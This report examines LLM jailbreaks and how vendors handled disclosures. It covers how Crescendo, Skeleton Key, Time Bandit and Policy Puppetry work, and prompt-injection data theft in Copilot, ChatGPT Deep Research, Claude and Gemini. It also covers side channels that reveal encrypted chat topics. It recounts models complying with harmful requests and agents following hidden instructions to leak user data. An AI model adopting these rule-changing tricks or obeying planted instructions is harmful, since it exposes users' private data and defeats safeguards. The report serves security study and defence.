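The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open-weights models. Attacks in rare languages appeared to succeed 96.0% of the time when a program only looked for keywords, but 2.7% when an AI judge applied Souly and colleagues' stricter standard. Sending each request 100 times without a jailbreak gave success rates of 100% with the keyword check and 50% with the AI judge.

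Russinovich and colleagues used a better judge than a keyword search and read the highest-scoring answers themselves. Their judge also wrongly scored at least three successful answers from Claude 3 as failures.

### Three months' notice, and a filter that reads the conversation

The team reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft itself three months before publication. It sent each company examples and the automated tool, confirmed that the reports had arrived, and offered to help. No company complained or asked for more time. One company, which the researchers do not name, worked with them to improve its filters.

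Three months is about the usual 90 days, and much longer than the few days companies had before Zou and colleagues published their suffixes in 2023. But the companies did not produce a general fix in that time. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, towards the end of the period, and Crescendo worked on it too, though the model may have been nearly finished when the report arrived. In June, Russinovich said on the podcast that all the models were still susceptible.

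On 11 April Microsoft said it had updated the software behind its AI services, including Copilot, and adapted its input filters to read the whole conversation instead of just the latest message. Giving the existing detectors more of the conversation, with no other improvement, "significantly reduced" Crescendo's effectiveness. Microsoft also described an "AI Watchdog", a separate model trained on examples of attacks. According to SC Media's *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method*, it checks both requests and answers. Because it is separate from the chatbot, an attack that works on the chatbot may not work on the Watchdog.

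Microsoft did not report Crescendo's success rate before or after these changes. In the same announcement, it did report results for a different defence, which marks outside text so that models do not treat it as instructions. This defence cut the success rate of prompt injection from more than 20% to below what Microsoft's tests could detect.

The lack of a figure matters because two of the three Crescendo researchers later sounded less confident. Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote in *Crescendo* that they knew of no defence against jailbreaks spread over several messages, apart from output filters. Microsoft's conversation filter may have made the attack harder, but not by enough to count as a defence.

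### Skeleton Key

Russinovich found Skeleton Key one Sunday evening while trying out Meta's Llama 3 at home. He asked the model about its guidelines and found that it would amend them. He expected this to be a mistake in Meta's training, but the attack worked on other companies' models too, in some cases after he added a reassuring claim about who was asking and why.

Microsoft explains in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* that the attacker asks the model to add to its rules instead of dropping them. The added rule is to answer every request and attach a warning if the content might be harmful, offensive or illegal. A model that accepts the change can act as though it is still following safety rules, but it now gives a warning instead of refusing.

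Both attacks can take several messages. A Crescendo attacker has to approach each subject indirectly and start again for a new one, while a Skeleton Key attacker changes the model's rules once and can then make harmful requests openly. A filter can also recognise the request to change the rules more easily than anything in a typical Crescendo conversation.

Microsoft tested the attack in April and May 2024, and it worked on seven models:

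- Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct
- Google's Gemini Pro
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o
- Mistral Large
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus
- Cohere's Command R+

The test requests concerned explosives, biological weapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. Microsoft reported that all seven models "complied fully and without censorship", apart from the warnings.

GPT-4 resisted the request to change its rules when it came in an ordinary user message, but complied when the same request was in the system message, which normally contains the developer's standing instructions. Most chat products do not let users edit the system message, but anyone using the API can. Microsoft took the result as evidence that GPT-4 had learned to give the developer's instructions more authority than the user's. It did not explain why the newer GPT-4o lacked this resistance.

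### What Microsoft left out

Russinovich mentioned Skeleton Key at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, under the name "Master Key". (*MasterKey* (2023) is an unrelated program that writes jailbreaks.) On 19 June, a week before the official announcement, he described it on the podcast in enough detail for a listener to try it. The 26 June announcement included a screenshot of a working example, and news sites reprinted the text.

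Microsoft says it told the affected vendors before publication but doesn't say when. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April, so no vendor could have had more than 62 days' notice before the podcast or 69 before the announcement. It is unclear whether Microsoft had told them by the time of the Build talk. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Details ‘Skeleton Key’ AI Jailbreak Technique* reported the disclosure but included no replies from the vendors, and none seems to have responded publicly or announced a fix.

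A 2025 note from the CERT Coordination Center is a better model for such a notice. It covers another jailbreak that affected several companies and has a separate entry for each, so readers can distinguish companies that did not reply from those that were never notified. Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI, for example, all received notification on 6 March and sent no statement.

Microsoft also left out how many requests it sent to each model, how often it repeated them, and who judged the answers. The Crescendo paper gives all these details. "Complied fully" suggests a 100% success rate, but that rate would be much weaker evidence if a model had answered eight requests once each than if it had answered hundreds.

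Microsoft said that a Skeleton Key attacker must already have legitimate access to the model, and that the jailbreak does not by itself expose another user's data, take control of the system or extract data from it. It had said much the same about Crescendo. This is true as long as something outside the model controls access to data. If a developer gives a chatbot access to every customer's records and relies on the chatbot's instructions to keep them private, a jailbreak could expose them, which is why David C recommends limiting a model's privileges.

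### Prompt Shields and the other layers

Microsoft's fix for models it hosted on Azure was Prompt Shields, a filter it had announced on 28 March 2024, before either jailbreak was public. Microsoft describes it as a separate model trained to recognise malicious prompts and block them as they arrive. It checks what users type and outside material, such as documents, for hidden instructions. Microsoft first released it as a preview and later made it a regular part of Azure's services.

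At the launch, Sarah Bird, who leads responsible AI at Microsoft, told Davalos (2024), in *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*, that developers need a separate filter because jailbreaks are "an inherent weakness of the model technology". Russinovich said on the podcast that the weakness could not be fixed in current models. In software security terms, Prompt Shields blocks exploits but does not fix the vulnerability.

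In its Skeleton Key announcement, Microsoft advised developers to use four layers of protection:

| Layer | Purpose | Microsoft service named |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | Block requests that look like an attack | Azure AI Content Safety, which includes Prompt Shields |
| System message | Tell the model to resist attempts to undermine its rules | None |
| Output filtering | Block harmful answers | Azure AI Content Safety |
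| Abuse monitoring | Spot repeated misuse | Azure OpenAI Service |

The Crescendo tests give some idea of how much the second and third layers help. The researchers tried two defences that surround every user message with reminders to behave responsibly, similar to a firmer system message. These defences made the attack's hardest tasks harder but had little effect on several others, such as election misinformation.

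The researchers also scored the models' answers with Azure's content filter, on a scale from 0 to 7. A white nationalist manifesto from Gemini Pro scored 7 for both hate and violence, so an output filter could easily have blocked it. A GPT-4 article claiming that climate change is a hoax scored 0, because the filter had no category for misinformation. Attackers can also ask the model to replace letters with symbols, which makes harmful words harder to detect.

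Layers work best when they fail on different attacks. An input filter that missed 20% of attacks and an output filter that missed 10% would together miss 2% if their failures were unrelated, but could miss as much as 10% if both missed the same kind of content.

### Research or advertising?

DailyAI wrote that the Skeleton Key research was partly an opportunity to market Azure's safety features. The announcement supports this. It names a Microsoft service for three of the four layers it recommends, and another section promotes the company's tools for building on Azure and its security products Defender for Cloud and Purview.

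Microsoft sold the kind of defence it recommended, but it may also have had good reasons to recommend it. It hosted other companies' models and could not retrain them, so a filter was the layer it controlled. Developers could follow most of its advice with another company's filter or their own. Microsoft also added both attacks to PyRIT, its free, open-source toolkit for testing AI models, so developers could check their products. Attackers can use the toolkit too. It probably helped them more with Crescendo, which takes some skill to carry out by hand, than with Skeleton Key, which anyone could copy from the announcement.

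A more serious problem is that Microsoft published no evidence of how well Prompt Shields worked. It said the product detected and blocked Skeleton Key, but not how often, or how many harmless requests it blocked by mistake. It recommended the strictest setting, which would normally increase such mistakes. Customers learned that seven models had failed, but had no figures for comparing Microsoft's remedy with others.

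Microsoft has repeated this pattern at least once. In *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), Russinovich disclosed another jailbreak that worked on many companies' models, added it to PyRIT, and mentioned Azure's content filters among the mitigations.

### Do the attacks still work?

Crescendo still succeeded about half the time when Chen and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2026. They were testing a defence against a different attack and had no stake in Crescendo. However, the models were no longer the newest.

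Crescendo has also beaten a defence that works well against single messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes tests on a model trained with "circuit breakers", which are meant to interrupt harmful output from inside the model. Circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8% in earlier tests, but an AI judge scored automated Crescendo attacks as successful 54.2% of the time. The judge's scores did not always match the researchers' view of success, so they repeated five attacks by hand to confirm that the answers were harmful. A vendor that tests a defence only with single messages could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

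Tests of a model may also be a poor guide to the safety of the product built on it, as was the case with Google's output filter in 2024. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) therefore audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI as consumer products, using adversarial conversations of several messages. It treated the model, the API and the chat application as separate layers of safety.

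There is much less evidence on Skeleton Key. Soon after the announcement, a journalist tried the published example on Gemini and ChatGPT for TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked*. Gemini complied, which suggests that Google had not yet blocked even the exact wording in that product. ChatGPT refused, but the article does not identify the model behind it. OpenAI may have added a fix, or the model may have been GPT-4, which Microsoft had already found to be resistant. No comparable figures seem to exist for the leading models of 2026.

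## Which reports have vendors accepted as security flaws, and which have they turned away?

Vendors usually classify an outsider's report as a security flaw if it shows that an attacker could use a model to take someone else's data. If it only shows that users can get a model to write something it should have refused, vendors usually call this undesirable model behaviour and keep it out of their ordinary reward programmes. Microsoft drew a similar distinction when it published Crescendo and Skeleton Key in 2024, pointing out that neither jailbreak exposed another user's data by itself.

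Cases from 2025 and 2026 show how hard that line can be to apply. Microsoft accepted one prompt injection, which could steal company data, as a critical flaw. Anthropic closed a report of a similar attack on Claude within an hour, then reversed that decision five days later. Google declined to act on hidden text that could mislead users of its Gemini assistant. Vendors mostly thanked people who reported jailbreaks or gave no public answer, but one report that reached the US government in June 2026 led to a leading Anthropic model going offline for almost three weeks.

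### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Employees use Microsoft 365 Copilot inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. To answer questions, it can search the emails and files an employee can access. Aim Security, a startup, spent about three months reverse-engineering the assistant and found that a stranger could steal this data by sending an email, as Goldman reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025).

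In an attack that Aim named EchoLeak, the attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. When Copilot reads them, it collects sensitive data from elsewhere in the employee's account and puts it into an outgoing request that the attacker can observe. The employee does not have to click on anything.

EchoLeak was a prompt injection, a type of attack that may never have a complete fix. But it also needed a way to send the data out, which a vendor can block without making the model immune to hidden instructions. Microsoft told Goldman only that it had updated its products and was adding further defences, so it is unclear which part of the attack the company blocked.

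Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim waited until 11 June to publish, well past the usual 90-day disclosure window. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss said the repair took unusually long, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

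Microsoft gave EchoLeak an entry in the public CVE catalogue, numbered CVE-2025-32711. Each entry names the affected product, briefly describes the flaw and has a permanent number, so that vendors, customers and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations issue the numbers, and Microsoft does so for its own products. Microsoft describes EchoLeak as "AI command injection", as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

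Entries usually include a severity score from 0 to 10. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The entry shows that Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a flaw in its product, even though the fault involved a model following the wrong instructions and customers had nothing to install. An entry does not certify that a fix is complete.

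The lack of an entry does not mean that a vendor rejected a report. OpenAI generally creates no entries for flaws on its own servers, but it fixed the flaw behind ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. A hidden instruction in an email could make the tool search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI received the report in June 2025, fixed the flaw in early August and confirmed the fix in September.

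### The Claude report that Anthropic closed in an hour

In autumn 2025, Anthropic let Claude run code that could reach the internet. The code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's computers, and by default could contact only a short list of sites, mainly for downloading software packages. The list also included Anthropic's API.

In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude save a user's private data to a file, then upload the file to the attacker's Anthropic account. In his demonstration, the stolen data was the user's previous conversation. Claude often treated the instructions as suspicious and refused, so Rehberger needed several attempts to make the attack reliable. He published the method but withheld the exact instructions.

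Rehberger reported the attack on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for vendors. An hour later Anthropic closed the report as "explicitly out of scope", saying it was a model safety issue. Rehberger then published his account. On 30 October he added that Anthropic had confirmed such reports were in scope after all and had blamed a mistake in its process.

Rehberger had a good case for calling this a security flaw. The attack began with the model following a stranger's instructions, but the default network settings let the data out. He suggested letting the sandbox connect only to the logged-in user's account, which Anthropic could do in ordinary code, without retraining Claude.

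Anthropic had handled an earlier report from Rehberger very differently. On 26 May 2025, he told the company that a prompt injection could make Claude Code, its programming assistant, leak data through the system that looks up internet addresses. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10, reported a fix on 6 June and gave it a CVE number, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*. The harm was much the same in both cases, but the earlier flaw involved a list of commands that Claude Code could run without asking, so it looked more like a familiar software bug. That may be why Anthropic accepted it more readily, though the company has not said so.

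According to the security company PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw in Rehberger's October report but still had not fixed it in January 2026. That month, PromptArmor used the same flaw to take files from Claude Cowork, a newer product meant for people who do not program. The attack again relied on the attacker's own Anthropic account (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*).

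Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious behaviour. PromptArmor and Willison objected that ordinary users can't reasonably be expected to recognise a prompt injection. The objection is strong for Cowork, because users who hand over a task may not be watching each step, and the upload goes to an Anthropic address.

### Hidden characters in Gemini

Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes characters that most programs do not display. A person looking at a message cannot see them, but a language model may read them as ordinary letters. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling.

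The security company FireTail tried this on six chatbots. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek read the hidden text, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove it first, according to Cyber Security News. Gemini's access to users' email and calendars made the problem more serious. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar invitation that looks normal on screen but contains hidden characters that change what Gemini tells the user about it. A link to a scam website hidden in customer reviews could also end up in a shop's AI summary of them.

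FireTail reported an ASCII smuggling flaw in Gemini to Google on 18 September 2025. Google replied that it would take no action. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google's reason was that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking a person into doing something harmful). FireTail then went public, and by 8 October the OECD's monitor of AI incidents had listed the case as *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025).

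Google is right that a scammer can also lie in visible text, and that a user still has to act on the false information. But users can judge a message they can see, while Gemini repeats the hidden claim in its own words and users can't see where it came from. The usual difficulty of fixing a model also doesn't apply, because a program can delete the invisible characters before the model reads the text. Three competitors already seemed to do something similar. FireTail sells a tool that detects the attack, so it had an interest in publicity, but the comparison with other chatbots is still relevant.

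### Time Bandit

Outside researchers have had more trouble getting answers about jailbreaks. In November 2024, David Kuszmar found that GPT-4o could lose track of the date. If a user set a conversation in the past and moved gradually towards a forbidden subject, the model might stay in that period and answer.

According to Heise's *ChatGPT*, Kuszmar contacted OpenAI, which referred him to Bugcrowd, the company that runs its reward programme. The programme did not cover jailbreaks. He also approached several US agencies, including the FBI, without success. Finally he went to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the jailbreak under the name Time Bandit on 30 January 2025.

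OpenAI replied to the center. It thanked Kuszmar and said it was always working to make its models more robust, but did not describe a change. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) states that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability. According to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*, journalists at BleepingComputer still got the jailbreak to work on the morning of publication. Heise reported that it worked with small changes after OpenAI's response.

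The center's own tests may help explain this. ChatGPT deleted the jailbreak prompt and displayed a notice that it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway. One of OpenAI's checks had apparently detected the attack but did not stop the model from answering.

### Policy Puppetry and a note to seven vendors

On 24 April 2025, the security company HiddenLayer published Policy Puppetry, an attack that disguises a request as a configuration file that sets a program's rules. A model may treat the text as genuine rules and follow it instead of its training. HiddenLayer reported that the attack worked on models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, although some models needed slightly different wording.

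HiddenLayer's research director, Jason Martin, told TechSpective (2025) that the weakness came from the models' training data and was harder to fix than a flaw in code. The company recommended external monitoring, which it sells. Neither TechSpective nor SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* reported a reply from any developer or said when HiddenLayer had notified the developers.

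HiddenLayer also warned that the attack could reveal a chatbot's system prompt. Vendors disagree about whether this matters. Anthropic does not treat such leaks as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own system prompts, but a leak would matter more to a company that has put confidential information in its chatbot's instructions.

A day after HiddenLayer's announcement, CERT/CC published two other jailbreaks, one of them reported by Kuszmar, that worked on many companies' chatbots. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists seven vendors but includes a statement only from DeepSeek. On 27 March, DeepSeek called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in its system's architecture. It also said the model had made up the supposedly secret settings in the example.

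The center gave the others between 17 and 50 days' notice, with X getting the least. According to the note, various vendors had supplied statements and changed their services, but its list supports this only for DeepSeek, which promised to keep improving its protection. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected products, but the list has no entry for Microsoft, so it is unclear whether the company received notice.

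### How a report on Fable 5 led to export controls

The best-documented case of 2026 began as a disagreement over whether a jailbreak was serious. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but had much stricter filters against helping with cyberattacks. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

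The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's filters with what Fortune (2026) described as a simple request to fix some code. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an attack. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that these demonstrations were the main worry (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). It is unclear how much warning, if any, Amazon gave Anthropic before the government found out.

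Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, saying that the jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or "minor findings". It argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It later tested eight other models, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration.

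Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also opposed the controls, arguing that defenders needed the models to find and repair flaws before attackers did. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the measure.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had treated the Amazon report as minor but fixed the problem within weeks, while the flaw Rehberger reported, which it had agreed was a security matter, remained open for months. Government pressure probably explains much of the difference.

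Anthropic later listed what Fable 5 should block, and the list partly supports Amazon's concern. Users may repair code, but the filters should stop the model from generating exploits automatically. The demonstration seems to be something the filters should have blocked, even if an attacker could have got the same result from a weaker model.

The dispute also led Anthropic to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and is based on four questions:

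- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

If the answer to the first question is that the jailbreak adds nothing, it scores 0 and the other answers do not count. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon finding would probably score 0 or close to it. A jailbreak's score can also change over time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that revealed a now-notorious software flaw before anyone knew about it would be serious, but the same result today would score 0 because every scanner can find the flaw.

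### What the bounty programmes cover

The vendors' current reward rules mostly follow the line between stolen data and forbidden content. The table summarises the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's as reported in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*:

| Vendor and date of rules | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Other ways to report jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
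| OpenAI, March 2026 | Excluded | Accepted if it reliably makes a user's agent leak data or do harm | Private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Excluded | Data theft accepted, as Anthropic told Rehberger | An email address, invitation-only programmes, and a programme for cyberattack jailbreaks in Fable 5 |
| Google, October 2025 | Excluded | Excluded | Google invites reports outside the reward programme |

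Microsoft's handling of EchoLeak shows that the company accepts reports of prompt injections that steal data as security flaws, but it is unclear whether it would pay an outsider for reporting a jailbreak.

As exceptions, OpenAI will consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, and it accepts reports of answers that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. Google's earlier rules (2023) similarly excluded harmful answers already available online.

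Anthropic has run separate programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks. It first offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, then raised the maximum to $25,000. Both times, it invited researchers to attack filters it had not yet released. OpenAI's private campaigns have covered biological risks in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

### Is the distinction a good one?

Vendors have a practical reason to keep jailbreaks out of their ordinary bounty programmes. A bounty normally pays the first person to report a flaw, and Anthropic pays only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. But thousands of different jailbreak prompts can exploit one weakness in a model, as Zou and colleagues found with their suffixes. Under ordinary rules, a vendor would have to decide whether each prompt was a new flaw or a copy of the first.

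It can also be hard to tell whether a worrying answer reveals anything real. DeepSeek dismissed what looked like leaked settings as made up by the model. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting to OpenAI in 2026 that ChatGPT had exposed other people's private information. By this account, OpenAI's programme first failed to recognise the problem, then reopened the report, gave it the highest priority and paid $2,000. OpenAI had not approved publication of the details, so the account gives only the researcher's side.

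These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but they do not justify leaving researchers with nowhere to send one. OpenAI sent Kuszmar to a programme whose rules excluded his report. CERT/CC paid no reward, but it gave the jailbreak a reference number, tested it and got an answer from OpenAI. Anthropic's separate email address is an improvement on OpenAI's approach, although in its public rules Anthropic promises an acknowledgement within three business days only for reports to the bounty programme.

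Rehberger goes further and distinguishes safety, which protects people from accidents, from security, which protects them from adversaries. This is a good reason to treat the Claude attack as a security flaw, but the same definition would cover almost every jailbreak, since the person who writes one is deliberately attacking the model's safeguards, so vendors would still have to decide which attacks matter.

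Most of these cases can be sorted better by asking whether the attack harms someone other than the person using the model, and whether the vendor can stop it with ordinary code. EchoLeak and Rehberger's attack meet both conditions. Ordinary code mostly can't stop Time Bandit and Policy Puppetry, because an attacker can reword the request. The Gemini attack meets both conditions, which makes Google's refusal the hardest of these decisions to defend.

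A vendor that refuses a report can also lose influence over when the flaw becomes public. Rehberger published within five days of Anthropic's refusal, and FireTail within three weeks of writing to Google. Aim, however, kept EchoLeak secret for about five months because Microsoft was working on a fix. A vendor may also underestimate what others can do with a reported idea, as when researchers turned a dismissed report about encrypted reasoning into a working attack.

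## How did providers respond when encrypted chat traffic was found to reveal its subject?

In February 2024, a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel told AI companies that an eavesdropper could use the sizes of encrypted packets to guess what a chatbot had written. Most of the companies fixed the problem within a month. In June 2025, two Microsoft employees reported that packet sizes and timing still revealed a conversation's subject. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft changed their services by October, while other providers declined or never replied.

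Vendors had good reason to treat both reports as security flaws, since the victim is someone other than the attacker and ordinary code can reduce the leak. Fixing it completely is harder than protecting the final layers of Google's and OpenAI's models, which the companies did by restricting how customers combined two API options. This leak comes from showing users an answer while the model is still writing it, and few vendors would want to give that up.

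### What encryption leaves visible

Chatbot services encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard that protects most websites. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, or at the user's internet provider, can record the encrypted packets but can't read them. The recording still shows when each packet arrived and how big it was. Modern TLS encryption usually adds only a fixed amount to the length of a message:

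size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Most services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. This can put every token in its own packet. If a service sent its whole answer at once, an eavesdropper would learn little more than the total length.

Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies' applications, recorded an answer about Portugal for *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. A 95-byte packet carried the token "Port" and a 93-byte packet carried "ug", so each had 91 bytes of overhead besides the letters.

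If another answer from the same service arrived in packets of 92, 96, 96, 99, 97, 96, 96 and 92 bytes, subtracting 91 would give token lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1. If the space before each word counts as part of its token, these lengths fit both "I need more details about your rash." and "I need some details about your rash."

### Guessing the words from their lengths

The same token lengths can fit many different sentences. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so a sentence missing one of each could be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (*What Was Your Prompt?*, 2024) narrowed down the possibilities by fine-tuning T5, an open language model, to translate lists of token lengths into English.

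Their program first split each list into rough sentences at tokens of length 1, which are almost always punctuation because even the word "a" usually comes with a space. One copy of T5 guessed the opening sentence, and another guessed each later sentence from its token lengths and the previous guess. The program generated several guesses each time and kept the one the model rated most likely.

The team trained both copies on a public collection of GPT-4's answers, so they learned the chatbot's favourite phrases and habits. This helped a great deal. A version trained on ordinary web text found the topic of only 5% of opening sentences, compared with 53% for the main version. The full results for 10,000 GPT-4 answers were:

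| Result | Opening sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess had roughly the right topic | 52.8% | 38.0% |
| Guess was very close in meaning | 27.1% | 8.8% |
| Guess was exactly right | 12.9% | 1.1% |

The study's headline figures, 27% of answers reconstructed accurately and 53% of topics found, are therefore the rates for opening sentences. (The March 2024 version gave 29% and 55%.)

Weiss and colleagues also used a loose test for a correct topic. In one case they counted as a success, the chatbot had written that certain foods could help with mental focus and productivity, but the program guessed weight loss and inflammation. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user was asking about food, but not why.

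The attack was less accurate on most live traffic. It found the topic of 38% of opening sentences from ChatGPT's website, 41% from Microsoft's Copilot and 18% from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. In a separate test on subjects missing from the training data, the rate was 28%. Cloudflare reproduced the team's examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that an eavesdropper cannot check whether a guess is right.

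### The first round of fixes

Weiss and colleagues found the leak in services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cloudflare, Notion and several smaller companies, but not in Google's Bard or GitHub's Copilot. They contacted the companies on 1 February 2024 and went public on 14 March. Most of the companies acknowledged the report and patched their systems within the first month, and the team checked some of the fixes for them. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid rewards. Anthropic, Perplexity, Writesonic and CKSource did not answer repeated messages over six weeks.

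The 42 days were enough for the companies that replied. Waiting the usual 90 days might have given the other four more time, but they had shown no sign that they would use it.

To fix the leak, Cloudflare added a field called "p" to every message, containing a random number of meaningless characters. In its published example, the token " southern" comes with 2 extra characters and the token " a" with 29, so the shorter word produces the larger packet. Applications ignore the field, so customers did not have to change anything. Cloudflare added similar padding to AI Gateway, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models.

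OpenAI's changes are less well documented. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT's website padded its traffic and sent many tokens together. The API had stopped sending tokens in fixed pairs and varied the number in each packet, which undermined the method Weiss and colleagues had used on it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was a simple defence against the 2024 attack but could not confirm it.

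Claude's website had similar protection to ChatGPT's by then, so Anthropic's silence in 2024 does not mean that it never fixed the problem.

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft employees, trained classifiers to decide from packet sizes and timing whether a conversation was about one chosen subject, the legality of money laundering. Unlike the 2024 team, they did not try to recover any words.

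The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. For comparison, they asked each model up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They tried three kinds of classifier, one based on decision trees and two on neural networks, and kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data for the final test.

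The researchers scored the classifiers on how well they detected the chosen subject without false alarms, with 100% being perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, including models from OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes were usually much more useful than timing for identifying the subject.

An eavesdropper watching a whole network would also have to find a few relevant conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or therefore assumed that only about one conversation in 10,000 was about the subject, and estimated the classifiers' precision, the share of flagged conversations that are relevant. For 17 models, they estimated 100% precision when the classifiers caught 20% of the relevant conversations. For eight of these models, the estimate was still 100% when the classifiers caught half.

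These estimates are fragile. If a classifier catches a share r of the relevant conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000 × f)

The published figures are consistent with a test that used about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. If a classifier flagged none of them, its false positive rate f was 0 and its estimated precision was 100%. One false alarm would have raised f to about 0.000427. For a classifier that caught 20% of the relevant conversations, precision would then have been 0.2 / (0.2 + 4.27), or about 4.5%. A test of this size is too small to distinguish a nearly perfect surveillance tool from one whose flags are wrong about 19 times out of 20.

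Microsoft's public announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes the precision figures as projections limited by the amount and variety of the data. The test also covered only one narrow question, to which a model probably gives much the same answer each time. A broad subject such as politics might be harder to detect. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper could combine evidence from several messages or conversations, an approach McDonald and Bar Or did not test.

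### Who responded to the second report

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. They write that they notified 28 providers, but this may be an error, since 28 is the number of models and only 11 companies hosted them. Although Microsoft employees had found the flaw, the company's fix for the models it hosts on Azure was the last of the four with known dates.

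| Provider | Response to the 2024 report | Response to the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed within a month | Added padding in August |
| xAI | Not in the study | Fixed in August, method not published |
| Mistral | Not in the study | Added padding in September |
| Microsoft | Fixed within a month | Added padding in October |
| Anthropic | No reply in six weeks | Not published |
| Google | Bard did not have the leak | Not published |
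| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Groq, Lambda | Not in the study | Not published |
| Cloudflare, Quora, Notion, ClickUp, CopyAI, TextCortex | Fixed within a month | Not in the study |
| Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource | No reply in six weeks | Not in the study |

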